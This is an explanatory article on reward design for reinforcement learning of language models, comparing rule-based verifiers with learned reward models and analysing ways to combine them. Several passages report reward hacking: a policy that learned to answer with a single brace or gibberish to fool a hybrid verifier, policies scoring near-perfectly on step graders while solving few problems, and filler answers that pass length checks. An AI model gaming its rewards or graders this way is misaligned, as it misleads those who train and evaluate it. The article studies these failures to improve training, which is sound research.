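When a rule checks final answers in mathematics, it more often rejects a correct answer (a false negative) than accepts a wrong one (a false positive).

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. But the simplest verifier, which mainly compares text, accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, accepted 92% and 93%. In one false negative, the model gave an angle as 45° and the stored solution was π/4.

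False negatives were more common with harder problems and stronger models. The simplest verifier accepted 78% of correct answers on Skywork-OR1, a difficult set of problems. On general science questions, the three verifiers accepted between 35% and 58% of correct answers.

These rates depend on which answers GPT-4o judged correct, although GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) avoids using a judge by rewriting a known answer in a form that must be equivalent, so any verifier that rejects the new form has made a mistake.

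A language model can often identify 45° and π/4 as the same angle. Huang and colleagues therefore built hybrid verifiers, in which rules check each answer and a small language model rechecks those the rules reject. The model is given the stored solution, so it only needs to check whether two answers match, which is much easier than predicting what people would prefer.

They used these verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of general science questions. The table shows the best test score from each run.

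| Training data | Before training | Rules only | Rules and a model that was not exploited | Rules and a model that was exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

A sound model helped most in science, where the rules rejected correct answers most often. On DeepScaleR, the model was an off-the-shelf DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the other two datasets, it was a model of similar size that other researchers had trained as a verifier.

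Huang and colleagues made the exploited model by training the same DeepSeek model on about 20,000 examples of verification. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. During reinforcement learning on DeepScaleR, its rewards matched GPT-4o's judgements until about iteration 450. Then the reward surged, and later the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish.

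The precise rules could not prevent this, because the hybrid accepts any answer that either part accepts, including every wrong answer that the rules reject but the language model accepts.

Huang and colleagues then tried such tricks directly on many model verifiers. The off-the-shelf DeepSeek model accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, though no policy had exploited this in training. The researchers suspect their policies were too weak to find the error. If so, a stronger policy might find it.

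A verifier called xVerify-3B was much harder to fool. It gives its verdict directly, whereas the exploited model writes out its reasoning first, and text in an answer can steer that reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify-3B, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Written reasoning seemed to help the grader in the VerIF experiments, so it may make graders more accurate but also easier to manipulate.

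### Why false positives cost more

Random errors weaken the training signal by shrinking the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite acceptance rates from a test on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The rule checker accepted 89.6% of correct answers and no wrong ones, a difference of 0.896. A language-model verifier accepted 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.502. If these errors were random, the language model's signal would be a little over half as strong as the rule checker's.

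False positives seem to do more damage than false negatives even when this difference is the same. In a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards. When random errors reduced the difference to 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives.

The gap is likely to be much wider when the policy can influence the errors. A policy can harmlessly avoid some false negatives by writing angles as fractions of π, whereas learning to produce false positives means learning to give wrong answers. But policies do not learn to avoid every false negative. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the hybrid verifier's advantage over rules persisted with further training.

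A learned scorer can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Such a model would leave many correct answers unrewarded, but it would accept fewer wrong answers that a policy could exploit.

### Preference models on mixed tasks

In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested learned reward models that predict preferences. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. Some runs used one reward model or judge for everything. Another run used rewards the researchers chose for each task: matching the final number in mathematics, running tests in programming, the average of BLEU and a reward model's score in translation, and a reward model alone in conversation. In the paper's own method, also called RLAR, GPT-5 agents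 find a reward model or write a verifier to suit each prompt.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and on the harder Hendrycks-MATH, along with average answer length across all the tests.

| Reward | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: MATH | Qwen: length | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: MATH | Llama: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1,064 | 60.5 | 49.8 | 153 |
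| Skywork reward model (Qwen version) | 0.0 | 67.0 | 1,192 | 16.2 | 46.6 | 134 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 92.0 | 56.2 | 1,462 | 72.0 | 43.2 | 203 |
| Rewards chosen by task | 95.3 | 53.8 | 693 | 42.4 | 40.0 | 77 |
| RLAR | 93.7 | 59.8 | 986 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 142 |

Qwen scored zero on GSM8K after training with each of the three preference-trained reward models that gave only a score. The policies could still do arithmetic, since the one in the table scored 67.0 on the harder Hendrycks-MATH problems. GSM8K prompts asked for four hash signs before the final answer, while Hendrycks-MATH prompts asked for the answer in a box. The policies used the box for both, so the GSM8K checker rejected every answer. The reward models had failed to penalize this small formatting error, just as one could fail to penalize an explanation that runs two words over a 50-word limit.

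Training with GPT-5 as the judge avoided this problem but produced longer answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues put the difference at 30%, but the average lengths they report imply a larger one. Qwen's answers were 48% longer when it was trained with the judge than with RLAR, and more than twice as long as with the task-specific rewards. The judge-trained Qwen also got the highest rating for conversation, but GPT-5 gave that rating, so it may partly reflect GPT-5's preference for longer answers.

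The task-specific rewards sometimes did worse than the GPT-5 judge in mathematics and programming. They lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 60.5 to 42.4, while the judge raised it to 72.0. On LeetCode programming problems, Qwen reached 8.5% with the task-specific rewards and 21.5% with the judge. Qwen may have gained less from the task-specific rewards because it solved only 6.3% of these problems before training, so many GRPO groups would have contained no passing program to learn from. A judge can still favor the program that came closest. This doesn't explain Llama's decline on GSM8K, where it already solved most of the problems.

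### Choosing between them

How well a rule works as a reward depends largely on how much of the goal it captures. Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem covers most of what people want, but measuring how many words a summary shares with a mediocre reference captures little of the summary's quality. Gupta and Joshi report that programming tests, which are also rules, tend to accept wrong programs, whereas mathematics checkers tend to reject correct answers. In one audit, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

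The choice also depends on how hard the policy will optimise the reward. On DeepScaleR, the best checkpoint from the run with the exploited verifier scored 55.6, against 55.0 with rules alone. A developer who stopped there would have favoured the learned verifier, but the policy collapsed later in the same run. Testing the verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted the collapse, since it had scored higher than the model Huang and colleagues made it from.

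Learned graders that score each step of a solution can fail even more severely. In *Reward Under Attack*, policies trained on such graders earned nearly perfect scores while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

Learned rewards vary widely, however. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares three of them for training agents that operate a computer. A rule-based check also graded each attempt. Over 75 training steps, the part of the apparent improvement that this check did not confirm was 25.0 percentage points for a reward model called CUAJudge, 4.2 for SeekJudge and 2.9 for OS-Themis. OS-Themis was stricter than the rule-based check throughout, and its pass rate was still 13.9 points lower at the end of training. Its strictness may have left the policy fewer false positives to exploit, although the comparison does not isolate that cause.

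## Ways of combining the two rewards

A developer who wants answers that obey a constraint and also help the reader can use a rule reward and a learned reward together. But training needs a single number for each answer, and different ways of combining the two rewards favour different answers. Suppose the policy writes four new answers to the photosynthesis prompt. In the table, $V$ is the result of the word count and $S$ is the learned reward model's score.

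| Answer | Description | $V$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 words, but empty | 1 | 2 |
| B | a good explanation in 50 words | 1 | 8 |
| C | an excellent explanation, but too long | 0 | 10 |
| D | a poor explanation of the wrong length | 0 | 3 |

The user wants B. The rule alone gives A and B the same score, and the learned reward alone is highest for C. A good combination should give B the highest reward, because a policy that fully maximised the reward would then always write B. Real training may never reach that policy, so it also matters which answers get a positive advantage in a single training step.

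### A weighted sum

The simplest combination adds the two rewards, with a weight $\lambda$ on the learned score:

$$R = V + \lambda S$$

Passing the check is worth one point, so a failing answer overtakes a passing one if its learned score is higher by more than $1/\lambda$. C leads A by 8 and B by 2, which gives three ranges:

- With $\lambda$ below 0.125, A and B both beat C.
- With $\lambda$ between 0.125 and 0.5, B is best and C beats A.
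- With $\lambda$ above 0.5, C is best.

Any positive weight below 0.5 therefore makes B the optimal answer here, but the limit depends on the scores. If the policy found a failing answer that the reward model overrated at 30, B would remain optimal only with $\lambda$ below about 0.045. The rule result can't exceed 1, but a learned score usually has no upper limit, so over-optimisation can eventually raise it enough to outweigh any fixed bonus for passing.

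Even with a good weight, a single step promotes A or C along with B. The average reward of the four answers is $0.5 + 5.75\lambda$. A is above that average when $\lambda$ is below 0.133, and C is above it when $\lambda$ is above 0.118, so every weight promotes at least one of them, and weights between 0.118 and 0.133 promote both. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the GRPO advantages of A, B, C and D are +0.23, +1.35, −0.14 and −1.45. With $\lambda = 0.3$, they are −0.62, +1.16, +0.76 and −1.30. This side effect fades if B becomes common, because the average then rises above the rewards of A and C.

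### Rewards on different scales

With a weight of 1, the learned score affects the reward more than the rule result does, because in this group its standard deviation is 3.34 and the rule result's is only 0.5. The sum $V + S$ gives rewards of 3, 9, 10 and 3, so C's is the highest and the empty answer's equals D's. GRPO's normalisation doesn't change this order.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this dominance by the reward with the largest scale, and a second problem that occurs when two rewards rank answers in opposite orders. Suppose one answer passes the check with a learned score of 0.5 and another fails with 1.49. Their totals, 1.5 and 1.49, are nearly equal, but GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation and gives them advantages of +1 and −1, so a difference that may be noise produces a full-strength update.

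Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that normalising the total also loses information. Take two answers and two pass/fail checks, where one answer fails both checks. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately before adding them:

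$$A_i = \frac{V_i - \bar{V}}{s_V} + w\,\frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{s_S}$$

Here $s_V$ and $s_S$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group, and $w$ is an optional weight. GDPO then rescales the results over the batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Some training runs failed to converge without this step. The table shows the calculation for the four answers with $w = 1$, before the batch rescaling.

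| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule result, normalised | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Learned score, normalised | −1.12 | +0.67 | +1.27 | −0.82 |
| Sum | −0.12 | +1.67 | +0.27 | −1.82 |

B now comes first, without any tuning. For this group, GDPO is equivalent to a weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.5/3.34$, or about 0.15. The equivalent weight varies between groups. If only one of 16 answers passed, the standard deviation of the rule result would be 0.24, and passing would be worth about 4.1 points after normalisation instead of 2. If all 16 passed, the ranking would depend only on the learned score.

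Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, where one reward checked the output format and the other measured how closely the model's calls to outside tools matched the correct ones. Over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation gave similar accuracy, 29.3%, but 0% correct formatting.

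*MO-GRPO* (2025) had earlier used the rewards' variances to make them contribute evenly, after finding that GRPO could optimise one objective at the expense of the others. Later papers modify GDPO. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that separate normalisation is fragile when rewards are binary, tied or skewed, because a single answer can receive most of the total advantage. If only one of 16 answers passes, for instance, its normalised rule score is 3.87, while each of the others gets −0.26. The paper proposes quantile-based scaling, which compresses such extremes. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts each reward's weight according to how close the policy already is to that reward's maximum.

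Equal influence may also be undesirable when one reward comes from a learned model. If four answers have learned scores of 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 and 7.04, the differences probably mean nothing, but normalisation enlarges them until they count as much as the difference between passing and failing. *GDPO* tested only rewards computed by code, so its experiments don't show how much harm this does.

### A gate

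A developer can make one reward count only when the other is high enough, instead of adding the two. Liu and colleagues recommend this when one goal is much easier to reach than the other. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to satisfy. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

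| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy with both algorithms, but more answers exceeded the length limit. This trade-off is expected because short wrong answers no longer received any reward.

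Pyatkin and colleagues used a gate to combine their constraint checks with a learned reward model. The learned score matters only if the rule result is positive, and then only through a threshold of 7, which was about the average score their reward model gave:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

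The four answers get rewards of 0.5, 2, 0 and 0, which give advantages of about −0.15, +1.68, −0.76 and −0.76. The gate gives only B a positive advantage, which no weighted sum does. It also limits over-optimisation, because raising a learned score from 8 to 30 adds no reward, and a failing answer gets no reward for its learned score.

If the policy doesn't write B, the rewards of A, C and D are 0.5, 0 and 0, and A's advantage becomes about +1.41. The gate then reinforces the empty answer as strongly as the rule alone would, because A still scores half a point more than the failing answers and GRPO's normalisation scales that difference up to a full-strength update.

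A larger penalty would not simply solve this. If the penalty for a low learned score were 1 point instead of 0.5, A would tie with the failing answers and the policy would learn nothing from the group. If it were 1.5 points, A would score below them, and training would promote both C and D, although D is a poor explanation of the wrong length.

When a prompt has several constraints, the same gate can favour opposite answers depending on how the developer scores the checks. For example, filler might pass all three checks and have a learned reward of −0.5, while a good answer passes one check and has a learned reward of 1. If $V$ is the number of checks passed, a single pass is enough to open the gate, and the filler gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 while the good answer gets 1 + 1 = 2. If $V$ is the share of checks passed, the filler gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the good answer gets 1/3 + 1 ≈ 1.33.

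The gate can also be reversed. Suppose an answer gets 1 point for a learned score above 7, and a second point for the right length only if it earned the first. The rewards of A, B, C and D are then 0, 2, 1 and 0. B is still best, but C has an advantage of +0.30, which rises to +1.41 if B is missing. When no answer meets both criteria, this gate therefore reinforces good answers of the wrong length, while the earlier gate reinforces empty answers of the right length.

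A strict gate cannot rank answers that all fail it. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that takes the minimum of three pass/fail results, for format, length and diversity, so an answer earns 1 only if it passes all three. If a reward of this kind were applied to the photosynthesis prompt, with $S > 7$ as one of the conditions, B would get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Without B, every reward would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from this prompt.

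### Bands

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keep the rule in charge but let the learned score rank answers with the same rule result. Their method, HERO, places failing answers in a narrow band around 0 and passing answers in a narrow band around 1:

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, t & \text{if } V = 0 \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\, t & \text{if } V = 1 \end{cases} \qquad t = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

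The passing and failing answers to the prompt each have their own minimum and maximum, so $t$ runs from 0 for the lowest score in each set to almost 1 for the highest. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The band widths depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which Tao and colleagues set to 0.05 for easily verified problems and 0.1 for harder or mixed ones.

With a value of 0.05, the rewards of A, B, C and D are 0.95, 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, every passing answer gets a higher reward than every failing one, whatever their learned scores. B has the highest reward, but the advantages are +0.90, +1.09, −0.90 and −1.09, so training promotes A, the empty answer, almost as strongly as B, the good one.

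This result is poor for a word limit but sensible for mathematics, which HERO was designed for. In mathematics, A would be a correct solution that the reward model gives a low score, and C would be a persuasive solution with the wrong answer. Bands work well when the rule captures most of what the developer wants.

The narrow bands also don't limit the learned score's influence when every answer to a prompt fails or every answer passes. When every answer fails, HERO still gives the policy something to learn from, unlike a rule alone. But if the group contains only C and D, GRPO turns their rewards of 0.05 and −0.05 into advantages of +1 and −1. The learned score alone then determines the update, and narrower bands would not change that.

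HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the learned scores vary more. The weight is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out if it multiplies the rewards before GRPO divides by their standard deviation. It has an effect only if it multiplies the advantages or if the algorithm omits that division.

Tao and colleagues also tried a plain weighted sum of the two rewards, and it did worse than the bands at all three weights they tested.

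### Requiring every quality at once

A weighted sum lets a very high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a sum that largely avoids this. They call an answer good on some quality if it would be preferred to a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward for quality $i$ and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's. If the judgements of different qualities are independent, the probability of being good on all of them is the product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

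$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Wang and colleagues compare an answer with a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities with one that has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The raw rewards add up to about 4.39 for both answers, so a plain sum can't separate them. The chance of being good on both qualities is 81% for the first answer and about 45% for the second, so the log-sigmoid sum ranks the first answer higher.

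The transformation also makes improvements to an already good answer count for less. Under a KL penalty with a weight of 1, raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% would make an answer about ten times as probable with raw rewards, but only about 1% more probable with transformed ones. A reward model is unlikely to measure such a small difference reliably, so the transformation removes much of the incentive to exploit its errors.

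They tested the formula on two learned rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and a separate, larger reward model judged whether its answers improved on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums across the range of KL penalties. When the policy had moved only a little from the starting model, the gain seemed to come from balancing the two qualities. When it had moved further, the gain came mostly from less reward hacking. In separate runs with one reward at a time, policies trained on raw rewards overused lists or advice to consult a professional, and the transformation reduced both problems.

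The formula needs a suitable reference score for each prompt. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so a 7 may be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues therefore set the reference to an estimated high percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. Using the same reference for all prompts hurt performance. The same objection applies to Pyatkin and colleagues' gate, which uses a fixed threshold.

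Wang and colleagues combined only learned rewards, but their method can include a rule if the developer converts the rule's result into a probability. Suppose a response that passes the rule has a 95% chance of being acceptable on length, one that fails has a 5% chance, and the reference for the learned score is 7. The probabilities of being good on both counts are then 0.6% for A, 69% for B, 4.8% for C and 0.1% for D. If C's learned score rose from 10 to 100, its probability would rise only to 5%, still far below B's. In a weighted sum, the same rise would put C first unless $\lambda$ was below about 0.011.

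### When no good answer passes

The formulas mostly agree when B is in the group and disagree when it is missing. The table gives the advantages of the remaining three answers.

| Combination | A (empty, passes) | C (excellent, fails) | D (poor, fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Learned score alone | −0.84 | +1.40 | −0.56 |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.1$ | +0.95 | +0.43 | −1.38 |
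| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.3$ | −0.27 | +1.34 | −1.07 |
| GDPO, before batch rescaling | +0.57 | +0.70 | −1.27 |
| Gate on the rule | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Gate on the learned score | −0.71 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Strict gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bands of 0.05 | +1.41 | −0.59 | −0.82 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.01 | +1.23 | −1.22 |

Every combination except the strict gate promotes A, C or both. For this prompt, promoting C is probably the safer mistake, because a policy that writes excellent explanations of about the right length will sometimes hit 50 words by chance, and training can then reinforce that answer. A policy that has learned to write filler is much less likely to produce a good explanation by chance.

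Sampling more answers per prompt makes the problem rarer. If each answer has a 5% chance of being like B, the chance that a group contains at least one such answer is 19% with 4 answers, 34% with 8, and 56% with 16. Pyatkin and colleagues used 8 answers per prompt with their gate. On hard constraints, where good passing answers are much rarer than 5%, most groups would still have none.

### A constraint with a tuned multiplier

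A developer may find it easier to say "at least 90% of answers should pass" than to choose a weight. Constrained reinforcement learning takes such a target and adjusts the weight automatically. To maximise the average learned score while keeping the pass rate at or above a target $\theta$, it solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0} \; E[S] + \mu\,\big(E[V] - \theta\big)$$

The number $\mu$, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the current bonus for passing. After each update of the policy, the algorithm raises $\mu$ if the pass rate is below the target and lowers it if the pass rate is above.

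In the example, training with $\mu = 0$ favours C. The pass rate falls, so $\mu$ rises. When $\mu$ exceeds 2, B scores higher than C and the pass rate recovers. With a target of 90%, the best policy writes B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, for an average learned score of 8.2. A fixed weight can't reliably produce this mixture, because every mixture of B and C scores the same at $\mu = 2$, and at any other weight one of them scores higher than the other.

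The target applies to the average, so it allows some failures, and it doesn't measure quality. If the policy can't write B, it can meet the target only by writing the empty answer 90% of the time, which lowers the average learned score to 2.8. The developer could instead maximise the pass rate while requiring an average learned score of at least 7. The policy would then always write B if it could, and otherwise would write A 37.5% of the time and C 62.5% of the time.

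In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used constraints to stop over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, a formula that compares the words in a reply with those in a reference reply. The other came from a trained classifier that checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. The usual approach would be to add the two rewards with fixed weights.

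One study first found the value of each reward beyond which quality, measured as the average of several other automatic metrics, began to fall. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the values found for each reward separately. The study then used the best pair as targets. Its best method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to reach its target and stay there. If a reward overshot, its multiplier could become negative and push it back down.

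This method scored higher than a fixed weighted sum with weights chosen from ten trial runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse, so the method needs accurate targets, and finding them requires some access to a measure of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the training needed to find the targets by searching for them during a single run. They tested only two rewards on one small model and did not have people rate the replies.

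Adjusting the multipliers can also make training unstable. Standard theory guarantees only that the average of the policies over training approaches a solution, not that the final policy does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applies the multiplier method to a learned reward and a learned cost, and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts it to GRPO.

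Some methods use this language but keep the multiplier fixed. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its fixed multipliers do not solve a constrained problem, and its reward is in effect a weighted sum. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also fixes the multiplier, but applies the penalty only when the average cost exceeds a limit. In the example, this kind of penalty, set above 2 points per unit of shortfall in the pass rate, would lead to exactly 90% B and 10% C, because the penalty disappears once the target is met.

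### Different rewards for different prompts

A developer can use the rule on some prompts and the learned reward on others, so that the two scores are never combined. The task-specific rewards in the *RLAR* experiments did this, using code for mathematics and a reward model for conversation. GRPO normalises each prompt's rewards separately, so differences in scale between the two rewards don't matter. The balance depends mainly on how many prompts use each reward.

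If the developer assigned the reward at random, each prompt would use the rule about half the time and the learned score the other half. The average update would favour the same answers as GDPO with equal weights, and B would come first. B would stay first as long as the rule applied more than about 23% of the time.

In practice, developers usually apply the rule to prompts that contain constraints and the learned reward to open-ended ones. The optimal policy then writes the best explanation it can when the user sets no limit, but when the user asks for 50 words, A and B earn the same reward. Good habits from the open-ended prompts may carry over, since the same network answers both types, but the reward doesn't require it. This arrangement works best when the rule covers nearly everything that matters on the prompts assigned to it.

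### One reward after the other

The rewards can also be used in successive stages of training. Suppose a first stage uses the learned score with a KL penalty of weight $\beta_1$, and a second uses the rule with weight $\beta_2$ and takes the result of the first stage as its reference model. Applying the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty twice gives a final policy of

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\; e^{S/\beta_1}\; e^{V/\beta_2}$$

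This is also the best policy for a weighted sum with $\lambda = \beta_2/\beta_1$, so in theory, training in stages gives the same result as adding the rewards, and the order of the stages doesn't matter. The table starts from equal probabilities and uses $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 0.2$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.1$.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
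| After the learned reward | 1.3% | 26.0% | 70.6% | 2.1% |
| After the rule reward | 4.7% | 93.6% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The first stage makes B 20 times as common as A. The rule gives both the same reward, so the second stage preserves that ratio while removing the failing answers.

Real training can fall well short of this. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on rules after preference training, and the model lost much of what the earlier stage had added. One likely reason is that a weak penalty does little to preserve the ratio. With $\beta_2 = 0.001$, a policy that always wrote A would score only about 0.003 points below the best possible policy, a difference that random variation in training could easily hide. With $\beta_2 = 0.2$, the gap would be 0.6 points. Hard constraints cause a separate problem when the model from the first stage meets a constraint more often with filler than with a good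 answer, because even a perfectly trained second stage will preserve that ratio.

A weak penalty also makes the order of the stages matter more, because the later stage can undo the earlier one. In the example, if the learned reward came second and the penalty weight were 0.2 instead of 2, the final policy would write C 99% of the time.

Preference training before rule-based training seems to help a model follow constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues applied the same rule-based training to two versions of Tülu 3, one from before its preference stage and one from after. The later version scored higher on both IFEval (89.65 against 85.77) and IFBench (30.6 against 28.6).

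## What mixing does to constraint following and answer quality

Training on constraint checks alone teaches a policy to follow constraints but makes its answers worse. Adding a measure of quality to the reward should preserve answer quality, though it may also weaken the incentive to follow constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this on Tülu 3 8B with the gate described in the previous section, which uses a learned reward model's score to adjust the reward for an answer that passes a check. The table compares the result with their run on checks alone.

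| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and a learned reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and corrects the result for length, the mixed run lost 1.9 points instead of 12.2. But its gains in constraint following also shrank, from 19.1 points to 4.5 on IFBench, whose constraints the policy had not seen in training, and from 11.1 to 5 on IFEval.

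The two runs used different training settings, so the reward model may not explain all of the gain in answer quality or all of the loss in constraint following. Training on checks alone typically took about 2,000 steps with 16 answers per prompt, while the mixed run took 1,100 steps with 8 answers per prompt and a different batch size. In a shorter run, the model has less time to learn hard constraints, and its answers have less time to get worse. A group of only 8 answers is also less likely to contain one that meets a hard constraint.

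The released version of Tülu 3 provides a third point of comparison. The Allen Institute for AI trained it from the same starting model, using only rule rewards for mathematics and IFEval constraints (*Tulu 3*, 2024). It scored 82.4 on IFEval, 28.9 on IFBench and 34.5 on AlpacaEval 2. It nearly matched the mixed run on unseen constraints and did better on open-ended answers. The institute had trained much more cautiously, with KL penalties of up to 0.15 in its trials. Some of its other runs reached 84.8 on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse elsewhere. Part of the damage from rule rewards therefore seems to depend on how strongly developers optimize for them.

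*Tulu 3* also advises against adding a reward model's score to a rule reward. In its experiments on school mathematics, the correctness check worked better alone than with a learned score added, and adding the score made average performance across benchmarks noisier. The two findings are compatible because a learned score adds little except its errors when the check already covers most of the goal, as in mathematics, but a constraint check leaves out most of what people want from an explanation. The mathematics experiment also added the learned score to the check's reward, whereas the gate ignores the learned score for answers that pass no check.

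### A bonus for answers the original model might have given

A reward model takes up memory during training, and a policy can learn to exploit it. Yoon and colleagues designed CALIF to protect answer quality without one. CALIF uses the term they found missing from constraint rewards, which is the probability of an answer given the request alone. It estimates this probability with the frozen reference model already used in training for the KL penalty.

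Before training starts, the reference model writes two answers for each prompt. It sees the request and the constraints for one answer, and only the request for the other. It then scores both by their average log-probability per token, given only the request. Call the score of the constrained answer $\ell_0$ and the score of the unconstrained one $\ell_1$. Normally $\ell_0$ is lower, because obeying a constraint makes an answer a less natural reply to the plain request. During training, the reference model scores each new answer in the same way, and this score $\ell$ determines the reward:

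$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is the share of checks that the answer passes and $\alpha$ is a bonus, set to 0.1. (An answer in the middle region that passes no check gets 0.)

An answer below $\ell_0$ fits the request less well than the original model's own attempt at the constrained prompt, so it keeps its reward for passing checks but earns no bonus. An answer between the two limits fits the request at least as well as that attempt and earns the bonus. An answer above $\ell_1$ is more predictable than a natural answer with no constraint, which Yoon and colleagues treat as a sign that the policy is inflating the probability. It gets no reward, even if it passes every check. If $\ell_0$ is higher than $\ell_1$, the middle region disappears and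 only the ceiling at $\ell_1$ applies.

Suppose the limits for the photosynthesis prompt are −1.4 and −0.8, and the policy writes three answers of exactly 50 words. A string of unrelated words with a score of −5 gets a reward of 1. A real explanation with a score of −1.1 gets 1.1. A short sentence about plants, repeated to fill the 50 words, might have a score of −0.4 and would get 0. Repetition can score this high because a language model assigns a high probability to a sentence that has already appeared several times.

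In a group where half the answers fail the check, a bonus of 0.1 has little effect, and the unrelated words get nearly the same advantage as the real explanation. But when every answer passes, GRPO's normalisation turns the difference of 0.1 into a full-strength update. Yoon and colleagues tried six bonuses from 0.001 to 1, and constraint satisfaction rose without a loss of quality at every value. The normalisation probably explains why the size of the bonus made so little difference.

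The table gives averages over the five settings that also had a training run on checks alone. Its last column shows the percentage of answers that met every criterion on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts.

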